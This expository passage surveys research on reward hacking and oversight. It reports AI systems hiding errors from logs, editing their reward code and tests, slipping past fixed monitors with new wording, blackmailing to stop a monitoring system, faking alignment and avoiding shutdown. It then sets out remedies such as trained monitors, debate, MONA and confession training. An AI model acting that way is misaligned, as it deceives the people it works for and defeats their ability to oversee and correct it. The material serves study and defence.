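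The test for pursuit of the score is the hardest to run. After training, the assistant can respond to a change in the grader only if something it reads reveals the change, so the developer has to describe the new grader or let the assistant read its code. If its behaviour stays the same, it may still be pursuing the score, because it may have missed the change, not believed it, or recognised the test. Sample size matters too. If the assistant hides errors in 30 of 100 sessions when the log counts towards the score and in 4 of 100 when it doesn't, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall from 30 to 20 could well be.

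A clear response to one grader doesn't by itself show that a system was pursuing its score. Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently in his test environment only because they responded to its particular inputs. A policy that pursues its score should also adapt to graders it wasn't trained on and find new ways to satisfy them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked more like such a policy, since they tried to evade a check that nobody had switched on.

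### Is the goal in the system?

These tests assume that the assistant has a goal to discover. People have disagreed since the early days of automatic control about whether a goal is a fact about a system or a way of describing it.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that some machines are purposeful in themselves, such as a torpedo that seeks its target. It excludes clocks, even though people design them for a purpose, because their movement does not tend towards any final condition.

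In negative feedback, a machine's distance from its goal controls what it does next. If an assistant tries to load a driver and tries again when this fails, the state of the driver controls its actions. If it rereads and edits the log until no errors remain, the log controls its actions. A script that issues the same commands whatever happens is controlled by neither.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that, under their definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also argued that a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Day would count as purposeful, since it would have reached a final condition at a definite time. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor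 objected to almost everything in their paper. They still held that people must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the inner structure of whatever performs it.

Requiring feedback rules out the broken clock, because its hands stay wherever someone moves them, whereas a homing torpedo turns when its target moves. But a hanging pendulum also returns to its resting place after a push, and hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Recovering from a disturbance is therefore evidence of a goal, but not enough to establish one.

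Daniel Dennett proposed judging the description by its usefulness. People can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as something with beliefs and desires that acts sensibly on them. He called the third approach the intentional stance. Any system that people can predict and explain well this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", a phrase Popa quotes in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. By this standard, the driver assistant pursues a clean log if assuming so is the best way to predict what it does.

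#### The case for relativity

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta list four properties a system needs to be an agent: it must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what it encounters. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a choice someone makes before examining the system.

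Whether a system hid something can depend on where we draw its boundary. Suppose the logging software drops error messages by default, and the assistant leaves the setting alone. The model by itself hid nothing, but the model and its software together hid the error messages.

Abel and colleagues start their argument about goals from a result in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, every policy earns the maximum, so a reward of zero fits anything a system might do. Even a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine the goal, and people need a further principle, such as preferring simpler explanations. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, though they describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later.

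*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of its case concerns a mouse in a maze that seems to want cheese. We could ask whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece, whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only later, and whether it wants cheese or just to stop being hungry. Each answer describes a slightly different goal, and there is no obvious place to stop asking. The paper adds that when two mice react to each other, the calculations soon become intractable. Glanville's *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* had already made the more general claim that purpose is a relationship the observer generates, not part of the system.

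Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle whether it was pursuing the measure either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. If a network does better on the task it was trained for than on the other, something in its weights must account for that, whether or not a classifier can find it.

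#### The reply from prediction and experiment

The best reply to observer dependence is that a goal is relative to a description, but some descriptions are better than others. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this definition.

An assistant might hide errors in 90 of 100 sessions where they would otherwise appear. Someone who assumes that it optimises for clean logs, and predicts concealment with 90 per cent confidence each time, gains about 0.53 bits of information per session over guessing, out of a possible 1 bit. Someone who assumes that it optimises for an honest record predicts the opposite and does worse than guessing. Both assumptions predict the same thing in sessions without errors, so more of those sessions would not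 help to choose between them.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which can be tested by experiment. They acknowledge that the result depends on the variables in the causal model, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites this in support of its own view. But once people agree on the variables, the experiment can still prove them wrong about whether a system is an agent. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion.

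On this view, the questions about the mouse suggest further experiments. A developer can test whether the assistant would still hide the error if the user had already approved the session, or if the log went to somebody else. Finer distinctions will always remain, but a distinction matters only if it would change the repair.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the experiments can in principle identify a goal if the observer sees everything, can design the environments, and can assume that the agent maximises its goal perfectly and keeps the same goal in new settings. Those assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Imperfect ability is a particular problem, because an assistant that can't repair a driver looks much like one that isn't trying. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a partial remedy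 from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), who first estimate what a model can do in controlled tasks, then compare its behaviour with the best that a system with those abilities could do.

#### Whose goal is it?

Popa, by contrast, attributes an AI system's goals to its designers. The system may choose its own sub-goals, but these serve ends that people set. In her example, an app that monitors mental health overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is uncertain. Explaining this requires knowing that the designers wanted to get people to seek help, so she traces responsibility for failures back to people. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, likewise describes existing artefacts as choosing only the steps towards a pre-defined goal, though he expects future autonomous systems to have goals independent of ours.

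This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, because a company that rewarded clean logs shouldn't be able to blame the assistant for producing them. But it doesn't help with diagnosis. The designers wanted a working driver, and that goal doesn't predict what the assistant did in the sessions that need explaining.

A developer can do most of the practical work without settling the dispute, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. The developer only needs to say what counts as the system, which goals were compared, what changed between sessions, and how well each goal predicted the results. Other people can check a claim such as "When a clean log and the driver's interests conflicted, the assistant's actions favored the log," and it justifies predictions about similar sessions. Someone who says that the assistant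 wants clean logs is also predicting what it will do in very different circumstances, and needs evidence from those circumstances.

### When a sound measure teaches the wrong goal

A system shows goal misgeneralisation when it remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

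The reward was correct throughout, and the agent earned nothing for missing the coin. Nothing in its training distinguished "reach the coin" from "reach the right-hand end". In another game from the same paper, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

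Marklund and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a means takes the place of an end, but in their case the mistake is in the designer's reward. In Langosco's games, a perfect observer with a perfect measure would have seen nothing wrong until the setting changed, and auditing the grader would not have helped.

As a relativist would point out, the agent's behaviour in training fits both descriptions equally well. This is the reason for testing it in levels where the two descriptions predict different behaviour. The agent may have no representation of the end of the level, so some people may object to calling its tendency to run right a goal. The test results are useful in practice whether people call it a goal or a habit.

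Varied training can help, but developers have to know which coincidences to break. In CoinRun, moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. The driver assistant's developer would have to notice that the newest version had always been the right one, and then look for everything else that had always been true.

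### Does the reward become the aim?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay for alignment researchers, Alex Turner argued that a system trained on reward need not end up wanting reward, although developers sometimes assume it must. In his view, reward shapes the network during training much as a chisel shapes stone, and there is no reason to expect the finished system to care about reward.

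His argument rests on what the algorithm does with the reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, after the policy takes an action a,

change in weights = η × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, η is the step size, and R is the reward. The reward only scales the change, or reverses it if R is negative. The network doesn't need to receive R as an input or represent it.

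A reward has no effect until the policy does something to earn it. Suppose an assistant could get an enormous reward by tampering with its grader, but tries this only once in a million sessions. In 100,000 training sessions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never tampers, in which case the size of the reward makes no difference. Africa and Ting's models did learn to inflate their reward, but they only had to write down a high grade to do it.

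A good objection to Turner's argument is that some systems plan by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest, so they do optimise for predicted reward when they act. The argument applies best to policies that act without such a search.

Broad training is another condition that favours pursuing the measure. An agent that learns one game can do well with habits that suit the game, but a language model trains on thousands of tasks with different graders. "Find out how this will be scored" may be a simpler rule than a separate habit for each task, and a model that has read about tests and graders already has the concepts it needs to learn that rule. The Hugging Face agents' long discussions of how the scorer worked suggest that such a rule can develop. Turner's claim was about what to expect by default, so it allows for exceptions and offers little reassurance to someone training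 a model in conditions that favour them.

A policy can do what reward favours without aiming at reward. An assistant that hides errors out of habit misleads its user as much as one that hides them to raise its score. The difference appears when the grader changes, because the habitual assistant will keep hiding errors for a while, whereas the one pursuing its score will adapt to the new grader.

### Does one exploit lead to others?

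If training teaches only isolated habits, a model that learns to exploit one grader should be no more likely to misbehave elsewhere. Several experiments have tested this prediction on language models.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14 per cent), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

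The early exploits did lead to tampering, but rarely, and the researchers had built the series to encourage that spread. A developer who inspected 500 attempts would have had an even chance of seeing no tampering. Training the model to stop using the early exploits reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models, without reinforcement learning, on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the scoring of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short function. The models then exploited scores in new settings. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave high marks. This suggests that they were pursuing the score by unfamiliar means. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers unrelated to scores, including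 encouraging a user to poison her husband. The researchers called their evidence preliminary because copying written examples of exploits differs from discovering them through trial and error.

Anthropic's 2025 study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, came closer to real development because it used the company's production training environments. As Jose and Stastny (2026) describe it in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models were trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Those that learned the exploits also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces misconduct in unrelated situations. Because the models had received hints about the exploits, the study is better evidence of what can follow once a model has learned to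 exploit its tests than of how often ordinary training teaches a model to do so.

#### A replication with an open model

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems from ImpossibleBench that came with incorrect tests and hints about how to get past them. The model could end a program before the tests ran, or return the expected answers without solving the problem. For comparison, they trained it on a version with these loopholes closed.

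They then looked for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop an AI monitoring system from being introduced. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand the model's role. An automated auditor also probed for eight other kinds of misbehaviour. Their overall score averages all ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

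Misalignment rose as the model began to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to do so. In the five runs where the model learned the exploits without any countermeasure, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Closing the loopholes prevented the increase, and so did telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

Most of the ten components are ratings by a judge model, so these figures aren't rates of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every component, so a blind spot in that one observer could affect them all. The scenarios were artificial, and the study used a single model.

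Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained some copies of the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find vulnerabilities. Those copies spoke well of reward hacking, kept that opinion when challenged, and approved of their own exploits. If their stated opinion had determined what they learned next, exploiting the tests should have done little further damage.

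Instead, the four runs that began this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the other five. If the documents made no difference, those four runs would have had a 1 in 126 chance of being the top four. Some of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more likely to disrupt the monitoring system. But learning the exploits widened the gap, and the result still held when the researchers left out the monitoring scenario. A model's stated attitude to exploits was a poor guide to how it would change after learning them, which is a reason not to judge what a system is pursuing by asking it.

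#### What spreads

Blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system earns no points on a programming test, so pursuit of the score doesn't explain it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associates reward hacking with being misaligned, and that training on one strengthens the other. In support, they trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and it adopted those positions after it learned to exploit the tests. The other traits a model picks up seem to depend partly on what it associates with the exploit. Pursuit of the score could explain editing a reward function or choosing an ignorant grader, because both would raise the score.

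The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking highly generalisable. The experiments support the narrower claim that it can spread after training that rewards it heavily. The extent varies from about one attempt in 700 to clear effects in every run. None of the experiments shows how far reward hacking spreads when a model finds an occasional exploit among thousands of honestly solved tasks, which is probably the more common situation.

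A developer who finds an exploit in training should therefore also test for unrelated misconduct, without assuming it is there. Standard questions may not be enough. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may pass in an ordinary conversation and fail when the context resembles the training that taught it to cheat. The tests need to include contexts that resemble that training, such as coding tasks with a visible grader.

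## Changing the objective, the observers or the training

Once the driver assistant's developer knows why clean logs and broken drivers keep occurring together, she can change the assistant's objective, the observers who score it, or how it is trained on their scores. More practice should fix simple mistakes, and more varied training is the first thing to try if the assistant has learned the wrong goal. The other repairs are for a faulty measure or a system that aims at whatever earns a score. No repair makes the measure perfect, so limiting optimisation is still useful whichever one she chooses.

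### Changing the objective

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, the system and a person share an objective that only the person knows. The system starts with a range of guesses about what she wants and a probability for each. It revises the probabilities based on her choices and takes the action with the highest expected value across the guesses.

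Suppose the driver assistant could delete some old files to make room. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the user would welcome this, a gain of 10 for her, and a 30 per cent chance that she needs the files, a loss of 20. Deleting them straight away is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the assistant proposes the deletion first, and she stops it whenever she needs the files, the average is 7. The assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction, because her decision is based on information it lacks.

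That reason shrinks as the system becomes more certain. At 99.9 per cent, asking gains only 0.02, and even a small drawback to interrupting her would outweigh that. This is harmless if the system is right, but Ryan Carey pointed out in 2017 that it may be certain and wrong. If every guess it started with leaves out something she cares about, such as her privacy, nothing she does can lead it to the truth. It will settle on the least bad guess and may treat her attempt to stop it as a mistake, so a wrong model of people then does the same damage as a wrong measure.

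The person's limited view causes problems even when the system's model of her is correct. Andrew Garber and colleagues showed in 2024 that an assistant with private information may serve a perfectly rational person best by avoiding shutdown, since she might switch it off by mistake. Scott Emmons and colleagues proved the same year that even the best possible assistant, which shares the person's objective, sometimes has to interfere with what she observes.

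The best practical evidence for assistance games comes from Minecraft. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reported in 2025 that an assistant trained this way significantly reduced the number of actions people needed, even though it had to work out what a player was building from an enormous number of possibilities. This tested whether the assistant could learn what someone wants, but not how it would behave if it could gain by misleading them. Assistance games suit cases where the existing measure is faulty and nobody can write out a complete one.

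#### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the more drastic change of building a system with no goals in the world. Their design, Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and weights them by how well they do so. The other answers questions with a probability, which it calculates by averaging over the theories. It might give a 30 per cent chance that the driver will load after a restart. Training would reward the accuracy of that forecast, whether or not the driver works or the user is pleased.

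People could use such a predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent runs a command, the predictor estimates the chance of serious harm, and a simple program blocks the command if the estimate is too high. The predictor also treats what people write as something to explain. If a log contains the sentence "installation complete", the predictor takes it as a fact that the sentence is there and separately estimates the probability that the installation succeeded. Ordinary training on approval loses this distinction.

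The 2025 paper is a research plan supported by theoretical arguments, so it offers no measured rates to compare with those of other repairs. The design could fail if nobody ever restarted the machines, because the data may then not distinguish a working driver from one that users merely believed in. Forecasts can also change events. A user who reads that the driver will fail may not install it, and a predictor scored on accuracy could score higher by making self-fulfilling forecasts. A program that queries the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal, then takes that action, is an agent again. The approach is most attractive when a system pursues its score, because it removes the reward for getting anything done.

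### Changing the observers

Often the objective is sound, and the problem is what the judges can see. A developer can then correct for the judges' beliefs, give the judges help, or replace a single judge with several.

#### Crediting the judge's belief

In ordinary RLHF, people's approval of the hovering robot hand raises the reward for hovering. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that it should instead raise the reward for grasping, which is what the viewers believed they had seen.

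They describe each session by its features, such as a working driver or a cluttered machine, and assume that its value is a weighted sum:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × worth)

rating = sum over features of (believed strength × worth)

If the training software knows the believed strengths, it can solve for each feature's value, then apply those values to what actually happened. Suppose one log convinces the user that the driver works and the machine is tidy, and she rates it 1. A working driver is therefore worth 1. Another log leaves her believing that a working driver and clutter are both present at half strength, and she rates it 0.4, so clutter is worth −0.2. A session that left a working driver on a cluttered machine is then worth 0.8, regardless of what its log showed.

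If no log makes her suspect clutter, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about the observations span all the combinations of features that can occur. Their condition is more realistic than the earlier theory by Lang and other colleagues, which needed a probability for every possible history. Their result also doesn't require an exact model of her beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal concepts of large pretrained models.

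They offer theory and no experiments, and the earlier simulations of belief modelling took the user's beliefs as given. Errors in modelling those beliefs could also do harm, since software that wrongly assumes the user was fooled will discard a correct judgement. The method suits a developer whose training software has more information than the judges.

#### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

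*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an opponent, called the monitor, instead of modelling the judge. The agent does its task and receives a reward based on the outcome that an ordinary observer sees. The monitor then reads the full record and either names a deceptive act, quotes the evidence and explains the connection, or reports that it found nothing. A fixed verifier checks the report. A valid accusation scores +c, a correct all-clear scores 0, and a false accusation or a missed deception scores −c. The monitor is trained to raise this score, and confirmed accusations reduce the agent's reward.

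Deception no longer benefits the agent once the average penalty exceeds the gain from deceiving. In the driver installation example, suppression looked 0.35 better than a plain attempt, so with an average penalty above 0.35, training would reinforce the plain attempt instead.

The verifier can make some mistakes without changing which report scores best. When the agent has behaved well, the right report scores 0 and a wrong one scores −c. If the verifier's score for any given report is off by at most ε on average, the right report still scores higher on average as long as c > 2ε. Li and colleagues prove that behaviour is then still honest in every equilibrium of the game if the penalty is large enough.

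They tested the method on three small models, which they had first trained on reward alone. The models played professionals with something to hide, answered questions with a forbidden source of correct answers within reach, and shopped online with forbidden tools available. These are the results for the largest, Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Deceptive role-play answers (%) | Questions on which it used the forbidden source (%) | Questions answered correctly without it (%) | Purchases completed without forbidden tools (%) |
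|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 30.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 80.1 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 76.6 |
| Fixed monitor that cites evidence | 96.6 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 80.5 |
| Monitor that keeps learning | 7.2 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 85.9 |
| Smaller monitor that keeps learning | 5.6 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 85.2 |

The fixed monitors caught simple deception early in training, but the agents then found wording that got past them, and training reinforced that wording. One agent invented a respectable reason for recommending brands that earned it a secret commission. Another admitted an error but presented a malicious act as an accident. A monitor that learns can adapt to such changes, and in these tests it didn't need to be as capable as the agent.

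Li and colleagues write that training on reward alone drives deception to nearly 100 per cent on all tasks, but this training lowered Qwen3-8B's role-play rate from 69.0 to 30.9 per cent. The role-play figures depend on a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which disagreed with people on 6.7 per cent of a sample, so a rate of 7 per cent is about as large as that disagreement. The figures for forbidden sources and tools don't depend on a judge and are stronger evidence.

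The proof also concerns the verifier's worst error, whereas the experiments estimated its average error. For a verifier built on Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.485c, just under the limit of 0.5c, so its worst errors almost certainly exceeded the limit. The method suits an agent whose full record contains evidence that is missing from its result. It can't help if the agent can edit the record, and nobody knows yet whether a small monitor could effectively check a model far larger than these.

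#### What the model knows and the record doesn't show

Sometimes the missing fact exists only inside the model, for example whether it predicts that the driver will fail. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center set out this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. A developer could train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions from the model's internal activity, on cases where people know the answers. Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the model's internal information into answers, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the evidence. They disagree only where the person would be wrong, and nobody has correct labels for those cases.

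In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in how well true answers could be told from false ones. The classifiers recovered 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train them. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One of the most effective ways to extract the fact was to write the beginning of the model's answer for it.

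In both studies the researchers had planted the concealment and knew the answers. The results are encouraging because they show that a model's knowledge can be accessible even when its answer is false. They don't show that a reporter would translate the model's knowledge rather than imitate people on a question nobody can answer.

#### Dividing the judgement among specialists

A judge may also lack the knowledge to recognise a right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that a specialist can often rule out an answer. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can still say that it isn't heart disease.

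Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, each in the field of one specialist. The developer picks a specialist at random for each question and asks whether the answer lies in that field. If the reply is no, one option is out. Let q be the share of such questions on which the AI system avoided the excluded option. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90 per cent, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. A rejection contains less information than a full answer, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many rejections as full answers for the same precision, where K is the number of options. This ratio is nearly four in the example above, but 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent.

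On 300 medical exam questions per run, the estimate from rejections averaged 92.67 per cent, compared with 92.66 per cent from the full answer key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it averaged 10.75 per cent, compared with 19.35 per cent from the ordinary labels. Combining a few full answers with many rejections gave steadier results. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

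The specialists' replies came from answer keys, so they were never wrong. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies those mistakes. If the system's true accuracy is 70 per cent and 2 per cent of rejections wrongly exclude the correct answer, the estimate falls to about 66 per cent with four options and about 50 per cent with 16. The method suits questions that cross several fields and have a short list of possible answers, but most of an AI agent's work doesn't take that form.

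#### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to judge work that is too long for anyone to check. One model defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims, the attacker picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the dispute is about something a person can check quickly. A debate about a large change to a program might end with which version of a library the company's servers run.

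A dishonest defender can defeat this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime. Both models can run a fast test that shows the claim is false, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no actual factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the attacker can't tell which to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose by itself in early experiments.

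*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, that changes who has to find the flaw. The attacker becomes an estimator, who gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The defender, now called the prover, has to pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim, and a person decides the last round.

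In the example, the estimator can give each range a 1 in 10 chance of containing a factor. The prover hasn't located the factor either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, and its argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average gain without much more computing power than the prover has.

An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do fails only when at least a quarter of the supporting studies are overturned, so ρ is 4. A correct argument that depends delicately on every step can lose. This failure is safe, but it rules out some good work.

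The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected. The guarantee also weakens as debates get deeper. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of claims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/4,096. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows with the square of that denominator, so "not much more computing power" could mean a great deal in practice.

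Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide proofs, and the experimental evidence comes from simpler debates. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Part of the benefit may depend on the judges being able to check quotations, which would not be possible in every task.

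Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, object that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters are free to choose how they reach it. In a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater can win honestly while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. A reader then learns the right answer along with whatever else the debater wanted to convey.

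Holland and colleagues analyse an older debate protocol in which the debater reports a probability at every step and can tilt each report slightly. A small enough tilt barely affects the debater's chance of winning, but the leaked information grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the tilt. With the smallest constants in their theorem, a safe tilt is below 1/2,400, so the guaranteed leak becomes substantial only after about six million steps. But human arguments allow far more freedom than these reports, and a debater who can choose among honest examples may need only a few.

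Their partial remedy checks the average tilt over a window of recent steps, which catches persistent tilts that no single step reveals. An honest debater still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one with a large enough tilt wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and tilts that alternate in direction would average out. Their measure also counts any leaked information, helpful or harmful. The objection matters little to someone who wants only a correct verdict, but it matters a lot if the same readers will go on to make other decisions.

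### Changing the training

A developer can also leave the objective and the observers alone and change which behaviour their scores reinforce.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such change in 2025, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which the overseer gives before seeing the consequences:

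ordinary credit = reward now + later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + approval of this step

In one test of MONA, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the session after the first box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. With MONA, it learned to push in only one, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and so would be rewarded only if the overseer approved of it. Two experiments with language models also showed that MONA could prevent exploits that take several steps, even when the overseer couldn't detect them.

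MONA does not prevent exploits that take one step, such as writing down a high grade. It also limits the system to plans whose merit the overseer can recognise in advance. AlphaGo's surprising move would have earned approval only if the experts had seen its point before the game was over. And if overseers learn over time to approve of whatever turned out to score well, the old incentive returns.

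#### Feedback that the action can't influence

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed decoupled approval for systems that can tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks for approval of the second, b. Suppose that carrying out a shifts whatever approval the observer gives by c(a). The average change in the policy's weights is then proportional to

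average of (approval(b) + c(a)) × ∇ log π(b)

Because the two actions are independent, the part that involves tampering equals the average of c(a) times the average of ∇ log π(b). The second average is always zero, since a policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely. Tampering therefore has no effect on average.

Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to any approval at that step. Ordinary training would give tampering 10 and honest work 1. With decoupled approval, if the policy does each half the time, both receive the extra 10 in half the cases. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours honest work.

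In a simulated world where agents could corrupt their feedback by moving objects, agents trained with ordinary methods learned to do so, but those trained with decoupled approval did not. The proof fails if the tampering lasts into later steps, or if it raises approval for tampering more than for other actions. The method also requires people to judge actions that nobody has carried out. Decoupled approval is therefore better suited to brief corruption that affects all feedback alike than to a sustained attempt to manipulate the grader.

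#### Permission and confession

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the consequences if a model exploits a loophole during training. The developer tells the model in the training prompt that the exploit is allowed, then leaves that line out when people use the model. The idea is that a model which learns to cheat against instructions may start to cheat in other situations too, and that giving it permission makes this less likely.

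In Anthropic's 2025 study of how misconduct spreads from exploited tests, one line permitting the exploit reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still exploited the tests more than 99 per cent of the time. Permission also worked in Jose and Stastny's replication, but their invented documents praising reward hacking did harm. The form of the permission therefore matters, though nobody can fully explain why. The method is useful when a developer suspects loopholes but can't find or close them. However, it doesn't stop the exploit, and it may only hide wider misconduct from ordinary tests.

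A developer can also reward the model for admitting a shortcut. In OpenAI's version, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues described in 2025, the model first answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by confessing. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

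That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. When it misbehaved in 44 per cent of cases, it confessed nine times out of ten, but when it misbehaved in 8.8 per cent, it confessed half the time. Li and colleagues note that confession training depends on models recognising and disclosing their own defects. It should work best on deliberate shortcuts and worst on mistakes the model doesn't notice. The grader of the report is also an observer that might be fooled.

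### Whose interests the repaired measure serves

Economists have long studied a similar difficulty, the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose actions she can't fully observe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the easily measured part of a job draw effort away from the rest, so weak incentives or a fixed wage can be better. Effort shifted in the same way at the help desk that stopped repairing faults.

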